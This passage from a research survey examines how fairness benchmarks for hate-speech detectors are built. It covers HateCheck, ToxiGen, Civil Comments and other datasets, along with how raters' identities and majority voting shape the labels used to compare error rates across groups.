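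Bias was measured with Dixon and colleagues' equality differences, which are sums over all the identity terms. The sum for false positives fell 25%, from 7.69 to 5.78, while the sum for false negatives rose 127%, from 1.22 to 2.77. If the test used 50 terms, the average deviation per term fell from about 15 to 12 percentage points for false positives and rose from about 2 to 6 points for false negatives.

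Rewording the template "Being [identity] is [adjective]" reversed the conclusion. The false positive figure was about twice the false negative figure with the original wording (3.71 against 1.91) and about half of it after rewording (1.66 against 3.42). A developer who used only this template could fix the wrong kind of error because of its wording.

The study covers one toxicity detector, and some of the rewordings shift the meaning slightly, since having "the qualities of" a gay man is not quite the same as being one. False positives remained the larger problem across all the templates combined. The results therefore give good reason to distrust the exact size of a gap measured on a few templates, but less reason to doubt that a large gap exists.

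Seshadri and colleagues recommended improving synthetic tests rather than abandoning them. They suggested using larger and more varied sets of sentences, and deciding what a detector should be able to do before building a test. They gave HateCheck as an example of the second approach.

### HateCheck

In *HateCheck*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) borrowed functional testing from software engineering, where testers separately check each thing a program should do. They first reviewed earlier research and interviewed 21 employees of 16 British, German and American organisations that work on online hate. Most of the interviewees had been targets of online hate themselves. Several complained that moderation systems remove counter-speech, in which people quote or mention a hateful statement to condemn it, so the researchers included tests for counter-speech.

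HateCheck tests 29 functions, selected from an initial list of 59. It excludes those that need context beyond a single text and those where people disagree about what is hateful, such as jokes. Eighteen of the 29 cover kinds of hate, including threats, slurs and hate phrased as a question. The other eleven cover harmless sentences that resemble hate, such as "I love immigrants", which contrasts with "I hate immigrants".

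The team wrote 3,901 test cases about seven groups: women, trans people, gay people, black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Most of the cases came from 460 templates. Ten trained annotators checked the labels, with five reading each case. At least four of the five agreed with the intended label in 99.4% of cases. The team removed the 22 cases with less agreement and, to keep the number of cases equal across groups, every other case made from the same templates. That left 3,728 cases, 69% of them hateful.

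Annotators agree closely on HateCheck's labels partly because the test leaves out disputed material. Its sentences are easy for people to judge, so a detector's score on them is weak evidence of how the detector handles borderline posts.

HateCheck's matched sentences can reveal large gaps between groups. Röttger and colleagues trained the same kind of language model on two different collections of tweets. The first model classified only 35% of the sentences about women correctly, compared with 69% to 74% of the same sentences about the other groups. The second classified 37% of the sentences about disabled people correctly, its lowest score for any group, and 52% of those about women. Since the two models had the same design, the difference probably comes from the training data.

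Perspective's score for identity attacks was about equally accurate for all seven groups, with 80% to 81% correct at a threshold of 0.5, so it was fair by that measure. But it wrongly flagged 96% of sentences such as "No Muslim deserves to die", more than 80% of counter-speech and 72% of sentences in which speakers used reclaimed slurs. If the people who answer abuse or reclaim slurs mostly belong to the groups under attack, these errors mostly affect those groups, even when error rates are equal across them. Functional tests reveal this problem, but comparing groups on matched sentences doesn't.

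HateCheck is also less precise than its size suggests. Most hateful functions have about 20 sentences per group. If a detector gets 16 of them right, the usual 95% interval for its accuracy runs from about 62% to 98%. Comparisons between groups are more precise than this because every group gets the same sentences, but a claim such as "the detector misses threats against disabled people" may depend on two or three sentences. Röttger and colleagues also warn that a good result shows only that a detector lacks a particular weakness, not that it will work well in general. Other researchers have therefore compared HateCheck scores with results on a random day of tweets.

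### Other languages

*Multilingual HateCheck* (Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues, 2022) extended the test to Arabic, Dutch, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Mandarin, Polish, Portuguese and Spanish. Native speakers with experience of hate speech research adapted the English sentences instead of translating them literally. The set has 36,582 cases and 34 functions, of which each language uses 25 to 27. Each language covers seven groups, but not always the same seven. Women appear in all ten languages, and lower-caste people appear only in Hindi.

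The multilingual test leaves out reclaimed slurs because most of its languages have no direct equivalent. It therefore can't detect one of the worst failures that the English test found.

Three native speakers checked each label, and they disagreed more than the English annotators had. Language experts reviewed the disagreements and blamed most of them on annotators who hadn't followed the guidelines, so the team kept every case. Keeping them is defensible for plainly hateful slurs that annotators had marked as harmless, but it means the author's label stands even where most annotators rejected it. The team published all the annotations and marked these cases so that users can exclude them.

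Röttger and colleagues ran the test on a model they had trained on Spanish, Italian and Portuguese tweets. It correctly left 89% of neutral sentences about protected groups unflagged in Polish and 84% in Italian, but only 49% in Hindi and 44% in Arabic. In Arabic it also flagged about nine in ten examples of counter-speech. A model that is tolerable in one language can evidently be unusable in another. The figures don't show which language's minorities fare worst, because the groups and sentences differ between languages.

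In German, the form of a group's name depends on gender, number and its role in the sentence, so a template with a single blank for the name isn't enough. These forms also make it possible to test whether a detector treats the masculine and feminine versions of a sentence differently. An English speaker of any gender can write "I am Muslim", but a German man would normally write "Ich bin Muslim" and a woman "Ich bin Muslimin". A detector's training data may contain one form far more often than the other, or in different contexts.

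For *Bias in Algorithms* (2022), the European Union Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) tested several detectors of offensive speech in English, German and Italian for bias, according to *Hate speech lost in translation* by the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin. FRA reported that algorithms may flag harmless phrases such as "I am Muslim" or "I am Jewish", and that there was also gender bias in gendered languages such as German and Italian. The gender result is a good reason not to rely on English tests for detectors that work in other languages. FRA called for testing both before and during use, since an algorithm can develop bias over time. However, its tests covered offensive speech, not hate speech alone.

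### Letting a language model write the test

Templates use the same sentences for every group, but real abuse varies with its target. People who attack immigrants often call them criminals, while people who attack trans people tend to write about sexuality or mental illness. A detector can pass a test made of sentences like "All ___ are stupid" and still miss these attacks. Writing realistic examples by hand is slow, so some researchers use language models to generate them.

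Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) used GPT-3 to produce *ToxiGen*, a dataset of 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups, half intended as toxic and half as benign. For each group, they collected 20 to 50 example sentences of each kind. They then gave GPT-3 five of these at a time, as a list, and had it generate the next item. Over 98% of the resulting statements contain no slurs or swearing, so a detector can't rely on those words.

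For about 14,000 statements, the researchers also made GPT-3 write against a detector. GPT-3 builds a sentence word by word, choosing among likely next words. Their method, ALICE, gave equal weight to what GPT-3 found likely and to what would mislead the detector:

Score of a candidate word = ½ log(its probability according to GPT-3) + ½ log(the detector's probability for the wrong label)

When prompted with toxic examples, ALICE favours toxic sentences that the detector is likely to label benign, and when prompted with benign examples, it favours harmless sentences that the detector is likely to label toxic. On matched prompts, the detector misclassified 26% of the sentences made with ALICE and 17% of those made without it. The resulting test is demanding, but it doesn't estimate how often a detector fails in ordinary use. It is also harder for HateBERT, the detector ALICE worked against,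 than for other detectors.

In a check of 792 statements that GPT-3 wrote for ToxiGen, most annotators took 90.5% for human writing. ToxiGen labels each statement as toxic or benign according to the examples in GPT-3's prompt, so a label can be wrong if GPT-3 wrote something unlike the examples. When annotators read a further 8,960 statements, they judged 90% to 93% of those from benign examples to be non-toxic, but only 58% to 67% of those from toxic examples to be toxic. Among the statements that annotators had already judged toxic, 94.5% were also hate speech. The paper gives this figure more prominence, but it doesn't measure the accuracy of the labels.

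If a detector flagged exactly the statements that annotators judged toxic, scoring it against the original labels would make it appear to miss up to 42% of the statements labelled toxic. It would also appear biased if GPT-3 had followed its toxic examples more closely for some groups than for others. The group labels can also be wrong. In the small samples of ALICE statements that were checked, only 60% of those meant to be about Jewish people mentioned them, compared with all of those meant to be about Latino people. Auditors have since used ToxiGen to test commercial moderation services, so it matters whether they used the original labels or the human ones.

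Jin, Wanner and Shvets (2024) tried to combine realistic text with HateCheck's structure in *GPT-HateCheck*. They asked GPT-3.5 to write sentences for HateCheck's seven groups and 24 of its functions, leaving out the functions about spelling. A second language model then checked whether each sentence matched the request, for instance whether a sentence that should contain a negation had one. It kept 4,731 of the 5,874 sentences.

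People checked only the sentences about trans people and those about no protected group. Of the sentences that passed the filter, 93% matched the intended label. Crowd workers judged that 79% matched the intended function, though they agreed little with one another, and one expert put the figure at 89%. Some of the failures are basic. As an example of a harmless word that resembles a slur, GPT-3.5 generated a sentence wishing someone a "transparent" day. Another example calls for the eradication of heterosexuals but is labelled "non-hateful" because they were not counted as a protected group.

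The new sentences exposed weaknesses that the templates had missed. HateBERT was clearly less accurate on them than on HateCheck for 10 of the 13 hateful functions, often because the hate contained no slurs or swearing. But the sentences about different groups are no longer the same. If a detector misses more attacks on immigrants than on Muslims, GPT-3.5 may have written subtler attacks on immigrants. The filter may add further distortion, since it kept 91% of the sentences about black people and only 74% of those about women. GPT-HateCheck is therefore better suited to finding what kinds of hate a detector misses than to measuring a gap between groups.

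More recent tests are more varied, but they also give the generating model more ways to influence the result. In *Socio-Culturally Aware Evaluation Framework for LLM-Based Content Moderation*, Kumar, Kholkar and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 Turbo write hateful statements about 300 targets. They then had it respond to each of 600 statements as 19 invented people, defined by traits such as age, religion and profession. A character who agrees with the statement produces a hateful post, and one who disagrees produces counter-speech. Language models, especially small ones, classified these posts less accurately than posts written without characters. But Kumar and colleagues also found that some models wrote disproportionately hateful posts when playing people from particular cultures, so a test built this way can contain the stereotypes it is supposed to detect.

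Other researchers have reused existing texts. In *Evaluating LLMs for Detecting Demographic-Targeted Social Bias*, Majumdar, Chen and colleagues (2025) combined 46,781 texts from twelve older datasets, deliberately using as little text written by language models as possible. They included ToxiGen but used its human ratings. Their collection also covers attacks on several identities at once, such as race and gender, which models were consistently weak at detecting. A template with one blank can't test for such attacks, and Röttger and colleagues had already listed them as a gap in HateCheck after a black woman told them that the abuse she receives is both racist and sexist.

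HateCheck's templates are still in use, for instance in Wang and Song's 2026 tests. But the sentences have been public for years, so newer models may have been trained on them and may do better on them than on new sentences of the same kind.

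## How are real comments labelled for the groups they mention or target?

An annotated benchmark consists of real posts, so it contains the slang, sarcasm and rambling that templates lack. Because the posts weren't written to mention particular groups, raters have to decide which groups each one is about, as well as whether it is hateful. Mistakes in labelling the groups can create or hide a gap between them.

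### Civil Comments, from collection to release

About 50 English-language news sites used a commenting tool called Civil Comments between 2015 and 2017. When it shut down, its operators made the comments public for research, according to a description on Hugging Face, a site that hosts datasets. Jigsaw then had crowd workers label them. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Jigsaw Unintended Bias in Toxicity Classification* lists 1,804,874 comments in the main set and 97,320 in each of two test sets, almost two million in total.

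For toxicity, raters chose between "very toxic", "toxic", "hard to say" and "not toxic". For identity, Borkan and colleagues asked questions such as "What genders are referenced in the comment?", and raters picked every answer that applied from a fixed list:

| Category | Options |
|---|---|
| Gender | Male, female, transgender, other |
| Sexual orientation | Heterosexual, homosexual, bisexual, other |
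| Religion | Christian, Jewish, Muslim, Hindu, Buddhist, atheist, other |
| Race or ethnicity | Black, white, Asian, Latino, other |
| Disability | Physical, intellectual or learning, psychiatric or mental illness, other |

The questions concern mentions, not attacks, and raters could count indirect ones such as "people who do not believe in any god".

Raters answered the identity questions for only 450,000 comments, about a quarter of the main set. The team picked some of these using models trained on earlier identity labels, which produced more examples of each group for the same amount of work. But this means researchers can't use the data to estimate how often people discuss each group. The models probably also missed some comments that refer to a group in unusual terms, because they were trained on mentions that earlier raters recognised.

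Several raters read each comment, so labelling it requires a rule for how many must agree. In the competition for which Jigsaw released the data, a comment was toxic if at least half its raters called it toxic, according to Hugging Face. Reyero Lobo, Daga and Alani (2022), in *Supporting Online Toxicity Detection with Knowledge Graphs*, applied a similar rule to identity, assigning a comment to a group if at least half its raters chose one of that group's labels. In their example, only four of ten raters chose "homosexual" for a comment complaining that "the gay" brings out the worst in some traditional Catholics, so the comment doesn't count as mentioning gay people.

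The finished labels showed that toxicity was much more common in comments about some groups than in others:

| Comments | Number | Toxic |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1,804,875 | 8.0% |
| Mentioning women | 53,429 | 13.7% |
| Mentioning men | 44,484 | 15.0% |
| Mentioning transgender people | 2,499 | 21.3% |
| Mentioning heterosexuality | 1,291 | 22.8% |
| Mentioning homosexuality | 10,997 | 28.4% |

The 28% can include toxic comments that don't attack gay people, such as one that defends gay marriage and calls the previous commenter a moron. The high figure for heterosexuality suggests that arguments about sexual orientation are heated in general, and many comments probably mention both orientations.

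### Three datasets that went looking for hate

Hate is rare in ordinary discussion, and *Social Bias Frames* (Sap, Gabriel and colleagues, 2019) cites an estimate that less than 4% of online content is toxic. A random sample would waste most of the raters' time, so researchers building three other widely used datasets searched where they expected to find hate. Sap and colleagues built the Social Bias Inference Corpus from offensive joke forums, extremist sites and older collections of abusive tweets. For *HateXplain*, Mathew, Saha and colleagues (2020) used a list of words to find posts on Twitter and Gab, a social network known for white supremacist content. Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues (2020) describe the Measuring Hate Speech corpus in *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*. They used models to estimate how likely each comment was to mention a group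 and how hateful it was, then sampled some kinds of comment more heavily than others.

| | HateXplain | Social Bias Inference Corpus | Measuring Hate Speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Twitter, Gab | Reddit, Twitter, Gab, Stormfront | YouTube, Twitter, Reddit |
| Size | 20,148 posts | 44,671 posts | 50,070 comments, of which 39,565 are public |
| Sampling | Keyword search | Places and datasets rich in offensive posts | More comments that models rated as supportive of a group or hateful, fewer neutral or irrelevant ones |
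| Mention or target | Called target, but harmless posts have group labels too | Either, but only if the rater finds the post potentially offensive | Either: the group a comment is "directed at or about" |
| Groups | 10 | 1,414, in raters' own words or from suggestions | 8 categories with 42 subgroups |
| Raters per text | 3 | 3 | 4 planned |

These choices limit what each dataset can measure. In HateXplain, 88% of the hateful posts come from Gab and 74% of the harmless ones come from Twitter, so a detector could score well partly by recognising how people write on Gab. The keyword search also favours explicit hate. Three words, two of them slurs, appear in 30% of the hateful posts.

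In the Social Bias Inference Corpus, raters answered questions about groups only after marking a post as potentially offensive. A post such as "Our lesbian choir needs more altos" would therefore normally have no group label. Researchers can use the corpus to measure how often a detector misses attacks on each group, but not how often it flags harmless mentions of that group.

The Measuring Hate Speech corpus has two unusual advantages. First, every comment the team collected had some chance of selection, so researchers can correct for the oversampling by giving more weight to comments that were less likely to be selected. A comment with a 1 in 1,000 chance would count ten times as much as one with a 1 in 100 chance. Second, the corpus replaces the yes-or-no label with a score based on ten questions, ranging from disrespect to calls for genocide, and adjusted for how strict each rater was.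 Hugging Face's *Dataset card for Measuring Hate Speech* classifies scores of roughly 0.5 and above as hate speech, and scores below −1 as supportive speech or counter-speech.

The public version contains 135,556 ratings, an average of 3.4 per comment. That average includes 70 reference comments that hundreds of people rated, so the average for the other comments is lower, and many of them have fewer than the planned four ratings.

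### Errors in the group labels

Raters can't label a mention they don't recognise. Reyero Lobo and colleagues describe a comment about gender dysphoria, the distress that many transgender people experience. Raters labelled it as a comment about mental illness, and none of the ten connected it with LGBT people. To find more cases, the researchers used a database of over 14,000 concepts related to gender and sexual orientation to search 18,948 texts from Civil Comments that had no label for either. They judged that 575 of the texts (3%) contained a missed mention.

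The 3% is a rough estimate, because the search relies on a list of terms that can miss references and produce doubtful matches. For example, the researchers read "hon" in "Most liberals are white hon" as a transphobic slur, although it may be short for "honey". The sample also contained equal numbers of comments about religion, race, disability and no group, unlike the full dataset. Still, if raters mostly miss slang and medical terms, the comments labelled as being about transgender people will mostly be the plainly worded ones, and a detector's errors on the others will be counted as errors on background comments.

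Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues (2022) explain in *The Measuring Hate Speech Corpus* that they removed raters who too often failed to tag a group in comments known to target one. This and other quality checks made the public version of the corpus a fifth smaller than the original. Even careful raters disagree, and in the Social Bias Inference Corpus, raters named exactly the same group about 80% of the time.

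Datasets define "target" differently. In the Measuring Hate Speech corpus, a group can be labelled as targeted even when a comment only mentions it harmlessly. Gupta and colleagues give examples, including one in which a Chinese Singaporean says that people of all races in the country are friends, and the comment is labelled as targeting Asian people. The label is correct under the corpus's definition, but it will mislead anyone who reads it as a record of attacks.

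The opposite mistake is to treat mentions as targets. Suppose a detector misses 40% of attacks on any group but only 5% of other toxic comments, such as insults aimed at a politician:

| | Attacks on the group | Missed | Other toxic comments that mention it | Missed | Missed overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 60 | 24 | 40 | 2 | 26% |
| Group B | 20 | 8 | 80 | 4 | 12% |

When comments are sorted by the group they mention, the false negative rate is more than twice as high for group A as for the other group. But the detector is equally poor at catching attacks on either group, and the gap appears only because a larger share of the toxic comments that mention group A attack it. A dataset like Civil Comments, whose identity labels cover only mentions, can't show whether such a gap comes from worse detection of attacks on one group or from a difference in how often toxic comments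 attack the group they mention.

Different definitions also make datasets hard to combine. In *Targeted Identity Group Prediction in Hate Speech Corpora* (2022), Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues could test a model on only 7,801 of the 27,665 posts in the Gab Hate Corpus, because the corpus records groups only for hateful posts.

Testing the same model on HateCheck required combining women and trans people into one category, gender. An average over that category would hide a gap like the one in the original HateCheck study, where one model was about half as accurate on sentences about women as on sentences about trans people.

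*How Hate Speech Varies by Target Identity* (Yoder, Ng and colleagues, 2022) combines Muslims and Arabs into one group because so many hateful posts treat them as the same people. This describes the attacks accurately, but the group's error rate can't show whether a detector handles harmless posts by Arab Christians about their own community.

Some groups appear in few labelled comments. Civil Comments has 2,499 comments that mention transgender people, only about 530 of them toxic. HateXplain includes a group only if it appears in at least 100 posts, and it leaves out sexual orientations and gender identities other than "gay", "heterosexual", "men" and "women" because they were too rare. Even 100 posts are too few for a useful test. If a researcher sets aside a tenth of them for testing and the detector gets two of those ten wrong, the usual 95% confidence interval for its error rate runs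 from zero to about 45%.

Disability is the smallest of the five identity categories in Civil Comments, with 5,559 texts. HateXplain has no disability category, although "retarded" is one of the three words raters highlighted most often in offensive posts. Caste isn't a category in Civil Comments, HateXplain or the Measuring Hate Speech corpus. Raters for the Social Bias Inference Corpus could have written it in, but they all lived in the United States or Canada and the posts were in English.

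Attacks on people with more than one of these identities are also hard to find. Raters for the Measuring Hate Speech corpus could select several groups, but the labels don't distinguish an attack on Black women from a comment that insults a Black person and a woman separately. Yoder and colleagues counted posts about Chinese women, for example, under both "Asian people" and "women", so neither figure shows how a detector treats the combination.

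All four datasets are in English. Yoder and colleagues looked for datasets that recorded targets without limiting them to a few groups in advance, and found only one that included other languages. *HateXplain* also includes raters' highlights of the words behind their decisions, and *X-MuTeST* (2026) adds similar highlights for Hindi and Telugu, which previously had none. Highlights can help explain a detector's mistakes, but a fairness comparison also needs labels for the groups involved.

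### Are attacks on some groups harder to recognise?

Even with perfect labels, a detector might do worse for one group because posts about that group are harder to classify. To measure how much the wording of hate varies with its target, Yoder and colleagues built a separate collection of posts for each of ten groups. Each collection was 30% hate, with equal amounts from each of the four datasets. They trained a small language model on one group's collection and tested it on the others.

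The results are F1 scores from 0 to 100, which combine the share of hateful posts the model finds with the share of its flags that are correct. Five of the groups show the pattern:

| Trained on posts about | Black people | Jews | LGBTQ+ people | Muslims and Arabs | Women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black people | 78 | 33 | 24 | 28 | 29 |
| Jews | 21 | 80 | 18 | 26 | 14 |
| LGBTQ+ people | 22 | 20 | 72 | 15 | 29 |
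| Muslims and Arabs | 39 | 57 | 28 | 77 | 30 |
| Women | 49 | 45 | 57 | 42 | 70 |

A model trained to recognise antisemitism was almost useless at detecting misogyny. Performance across groups depended more on the type of identity targeted than on whether the group was socially dominant. Models trained on hate about race scored 77 on hate about race and 74 on hate about religion, but only 42 on hate about gender and sexuality.

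Low scores away from the diagonal show a lack of relevant training, which developers can fix by adding examples. Scores on the diagonal are better evidence of how hard attacks on each group are to recognise. The model for women had 27,960 training examples and scored 70, while the model for Jews had 5,080 and scored 80. This suggests that attacks on women are probably harder to recognise, at least in these datasets, although less consistent labels would also lower the score. The number of examples may still matter when it is very small, since the model for men had 1,832 and scored only 47.

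Difficulty and bias can also occur together. In *Disentangling Hate Across Target Identities*, Jin, Wanner and Koya (2024) used matched HateCheck sentences to measure how much each group's name raised or lowered a detector's score. They then tested the detectors on the more varied sentences of GPT-HateCheck, with and without subtracting that effect. Without the correction, Perspective's identity attack model caught 95% of the hate against Muslims but only 62% of the hate against women and 55% of the hate against disabled people. With it, the model caught 94%, 78% and 75%.

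The correction roughly halved both gaps, so the group names themselves explain a good part of them. The rest may come from how the attacks were worded. This split is approximate because the correction subtracts the same amount from every score for a group, and because GPT-3.5 wrote the test sentences, which may be easier to classify than real posts. The distinction matters mainly for choosing a remedy. Undetected abuse harms women just as much when the cause is difficult wording, but adjusting the scores for the word "women" won't help detect it.

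Another approach is to compare comments that people consider equally hateful. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine language models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, answer the Measuring Hate Speech questions for 5,990 comments on which at least 75% of human raters agreed about the group. They used each comment's human-based score to predict the models' answers, then checked whether the answers differed from the predictions for particular groups. All nine models rated comments about Muslims as more hateful than predicted, and most rated comments about gay people as less hateful than predicted.

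The method already accounts for how hateful raters judged each comment to be, so milder attacks on gay people can't explain this result. But it assumes that raters judged all groups by the same standard. If they were too lenient about hate against Muslims, a model that rated it correctly would look oversensitive.

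## Whose judgement decides what counts as an error?

Comparing error rates across groups in a fairness benchmark means assuming that the raters judged posts about all groups equally well. If they misjudged posts about one group more often, their labels can hide a gap in error rates between groups or create one.

Suppose a detector classifies 250 posts about a group and 250 other posts, and two pools of raters label all of them. The pools disagree on only 20 posts, all about the group. The detector flagged ten of these, which pool A calls hateful and pool B sees as jokes between friends. It didn't flag the other ten, which pool A calls harmless and pool B sees as coded attacks.

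| Labels from | Posts | Harmless posts flagged | Hateful posts missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pool A | About the group | 10 of 200 (5%) | 10 of 50 (20%) |
| Pool A | Other | 10 of 200 (5%) | 10 of 50 (20%) |
| Pool B | About the group | 20 of 200 (10%) | 20 of 50 (40%) |
| Pool B | Other | 10 of 200 (5%) | 10 of 50 (20%) |

The detector makes the same decisions in both comparisons. It treats the groups equally when scored against pool A's labels, but it makes both false positives and false negatives twice as often on posts about the group when scored against pool B's. The pools disagree on only 8% of those posts, and we can't tell from the error rates which pool is right.

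### Raters' attitudes and identities

Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues asked 641 people in the United States how offensive and how racist they found 15 posts (*Annotators with Attitudes*, 2021). Five posts were racist about Black people, five were in African American English (a group of dialects common among Black Americans) and five only contained swearing. The raters also answered questions about their politics and beliefs, including a standard set measuring denial of racial inequality and resentment towards minorities.

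People who scored higher on that racism scale found the anti-Black posts less racist (a correlation of −0.57), and their scores account for about a third of the variation between raters. Race mattered much less: Black raters gave these posts an average of 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness and white raters gave them 3.59, and the two groups didn't differ significantly in how racist they found them. People who scored higher on the scale were also more likely to call posts in African American English racist, but that correlation was only 0.09. In a second study of 173 people and 571 posts, conservative raters again found posts in this dialect more racist and more offensive. A benchmark builder who balances raters by race could therefore still get labels that depend on the raters' politics. However, these raters gave their own opinions without a definition to follow, so their attitudes had more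 room to affect the ratings than in many datasets.

The researchers also compared Perspective's scores for anti-Black posts with the racism ratings. The correlation was 0.29 for raters who scored high on the racism scale and 0.17 for those who scored low. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, and it may arise only because low scorers called nearly every such post racist, which would leave little variation for any detector's scores to match.

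Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022), in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, used a much larger set of posts to test the effect of rater identity. Three pools of American raters labelled the same 25,500 comments from Civil Comments. One pool was African American, one was LGBTQ, and the control pool was neither. A third of the comments came from those that mention African Americans, a third from those that mention LGBTQ people and a third from the rest. Each pool supplied five ratings per comment, for a total of 382,500.

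The average differences were small. The control pool's odds of calling a comment toxic were 4% lower than the LGBTQ pool's and not significantly different from the African American pool's. The largest difference was for threats, where the control pool's odds were 29% lower than the African American pool's. But the pools disagreed about toxicity in both directions, so their disagreements largely cancelled out in the averages. Each specialised pool's average rating differed from the control pool's by at least one point on a four-point scale for about 12% of comments. Some of this is chance, since any two sets of five raters will differ on some comments.

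The two pools of raters disagreed completely about two comments. In the first, a commenter sarcastically predicted that people would call a white man who had shot two police officers mentally ill, not a terrorist. Everyone in the control pool called it toxic, and nobody in the African American pool did. In the second, a commenter complained that a news story had failed to mention that a killer was black and the victims were white. Everyone in the African American pool called that one toxic, and nobody in the control pool did. A detector that leaves the first comment up and flags the second makes two mistakes by the control pool's labels and none by the African American pool's.

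Goyal and colleagues then trained one model on each pool's labels. On HateCheck, the LGBTQ pool's model had the highest AUC, at 0.79, compared with 0.75 for the control pool's model and 0.71 for the African American pool's. On the Civil Comments test set, the LGBTQ pool's model had the lowest AUC, at 0.87, while the other two had 0.90 and 0.91. Someone choosing between the models would therefore need to know who labelled the test data as well as the training data.

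What raters believe about a group may also affect how they label posts about it. In *Hate Speech Classifiers Learn Normative Social Stereotypes*, Mostafazadeh Davani, Atari and colleagues (2023) gave 857 American adults 56 disputed posts about eight groups. The participants also rated how warm and how competent they thought a typical member of each group was. For each extra point of competence they gave a group on an eight-point scale, they labelled 3% more posts about it as hateful. This is a modest effect, amounting to about 23% more posts at the top of the scale than at the bottom. Perceived warmth made no significant difference.

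The same team found the opposite pattern in the Gab Hate Corpus, which trained student assistants had labelled. The majority label was less often hateful for groups associated with competence in English text. Training may have made the assistants more alert to attacks on marginalised groups, or those groups may receive more hate on Gab. The study can't separate these explanations, so it doesn't show that the labels are biased.

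Detectors trained on the corpus produced more false positives for groups that English text portrays as cold or incompetent. Raters had also disagreed most about posts mentioning these groups. Because the researchers counted any disagreement with the majority label as an error, some of the false positives may be posts that a minority of raters had called hateful. The three types of detector gave inconsistent results for false negatives.

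### Simulated moderators

Chen and Lee (2026), in *Whose Judgments Count?*, asked whom judgements about toxic comments protect once a platform acts on them. Their data covered 102,463 comments from Twitter, Reddit and 4chan. About five of the 16,221 American respondents judged each comment, saying how toxic it was and whether it should stay up. On comments that divided respondents, women were slightly more likely than men to want removal (33% against 30%), and lesbian, gay and bisexual respondents were slightly more likely than others (33% against 31%). Asian and Black respondents also wanted more removals than white respondents did.

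Chen and Lee then simulated pools of 20 moderators, running 2,000 simulations for each demographic make-up. For every comment, they picked one moderator from those who had rated it and applied that person's decision. They defined a group's protection as the percentage by which the removals reduced the average toxicity its members perceived. When the share of men in the pool rose from 10% to 90%, women's protection fell from 22.5% to 12%.

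Black and LGB users were less protected than others even when the moderator pool matched the US population. Across that pool and three others based on survey data, LGB users' protection was 9.3% to 11.4%, while other users' was 14% to 18%. Black users' protection was 10.6% to 13.5%, the lowest of the four racial groups. LGB users reached equality only when LGB people made up about 40% of the pool, although they are about 6% of the population. When five moderators voted on each comment, the pool had to be about 70% LGB for LGB users to reach equality, and about 60% Black for Black users to match white users.

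This may be partly because Black and LGB respondents' moderation decisions depended less on how toxic they found a comment. A moderator from one of these groups might therefore leave up some of the comments that its members find most toxic.

Part of the benefit of having one's own group in the pool comes from how the simulation works. Only 12% of the comments had ratings from two or more Black respondents, so one person's rating often stands for the view of all Black users. If that person is also the moderator, the decision will match the perceptions attributed to Black users. The effect is clearest for Hispanic users, whose ratings were the scarcest. Replacing the representative pool with either of two pools modelled on people who moderate cut Hispanic users' protection by 11 to 12 points, but the fall was only 3 to 4 points when Chen and Lee used a model to estimate the missing judgements.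 The shortfalls for Black and LGB users remained in this check. With five moderators voting, protection was 4 to 6 points lower for Black users than for white users, and 4 to 6 points lower for LGB users than for other users.

The simulation doesn't model any platform. It has no written rules, professional moderators or appeals, and its data contain extra comments that were likely to be toxic or to divide raters. Its measure of protection covers anything a group finds toxic, whether or not the comment attacks that group, and it has no matching measure of legitimate posts removed. But benchmark builders also combine judgements from a pool of raters, so even a representative pool may not make their labels reflect what small groups regard as hateful.

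### Majority votes and the alternatives

Researchers usually turn several ratings into one label by majority vote. This filters out careless ratings, but it also lets other raters outvote small groups. Suppose 80% of a group's members recognise a post as an attack on them, but only 20% of other people do, and the group supplies a tenth of the raters. A randomly chosen rater then has a 26% chance of calling the post hateful. With three raters, the majority does so 17% of the time. With 21 raters, it does so less than 1% of the time, so hiring more raters makes the group's judgement less likely to prevail.

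Letting any one of five moderators remove a comment didn't equalise protection in Chen and Lee's simulation. The gap between LGB and other users was 8 to 16 points under this rule, compared with 4 to 6 under a majority vote. This rule removes many more comments, which probably enlarges the differences between groups.

Goyal and colleagues recommend having raters from the relevant group label comments that mention it. In their experiment, the model trained on the LGBTQ pool's labels was less prone than the control model to score harmless sentences containing "queer" or "homosexual" above toxic ones about other groups. The African American pool's model improved on "Muslim" but got worse on "gay" and "queer". One targeted group's labels evidently can't replace another's, and a post that mentions both groups needs a rule for whose label prevails. Members of the same group also disagree, for instance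 about reclaimed slurs. The raters also have to read abuse of people like themselves. To limit this, Goyal and colleagues capped the share of comments that Perspective scored above 0.6 at 30%.

Dataset builders can leave open the question of whose judgement counts by publishing every individual rating, as Goyal and colleagues did. Researchers can then calculate a detector's error rates under each group's labels and check whether a gap depends on who is judging. This requires several raters from each group for every post, which is expensive, and a platform still has to decide whether to remove the post. Chen and Lee suggest jury learning, in which the operator has to specify openly which groups a detector should reflect and in what proportions, instead of letting a majority vote settle this by default.

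Recording raters' demographics is a poor substitute for keeping their individual ratings. Cai and Zafarani (2026), in *When Does Demographic Information Help?*, trained models to predict individual raters' judgements in the Measuring Hate Speech corpus. Adding the raters' demographics improved AUC by at most 0.006. On a smaller set of offensiveness ratings, the effect ranged from a slight loss to a gain of 0.075. Demographics helped most on comments that raters disagreed about. Cai and Zafarani discuss the ecological fallacy, the mistake of assuming that a group pattern holds for each member, as one possible explanation for weak results.

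A detector's agreement with a group can also be fragile. Urbinati and colleagues found that some models predicted minority raters' labels accurately but with low confidence, so a small change in the classification threshold could reverse many of those decisions.

Under strict written guidelines, raters apply a rule instead of giving an opinion. This makes labels more consistent, but it doesn't guarantee that they are fair. Sap and colleagues point out that bias against African American English persists in some datasets whose raters had detailed definitions. Guidelines can also be hard to enforce. Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues gave participants a one-sentence definition of hate speech and had to exclude 371 of the 1,228 people they recruited for failing basic checks. Whoever writes the guidelines also decides what counts as hate speech, so the labels may reflect one company's policy.

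### Language models as raters

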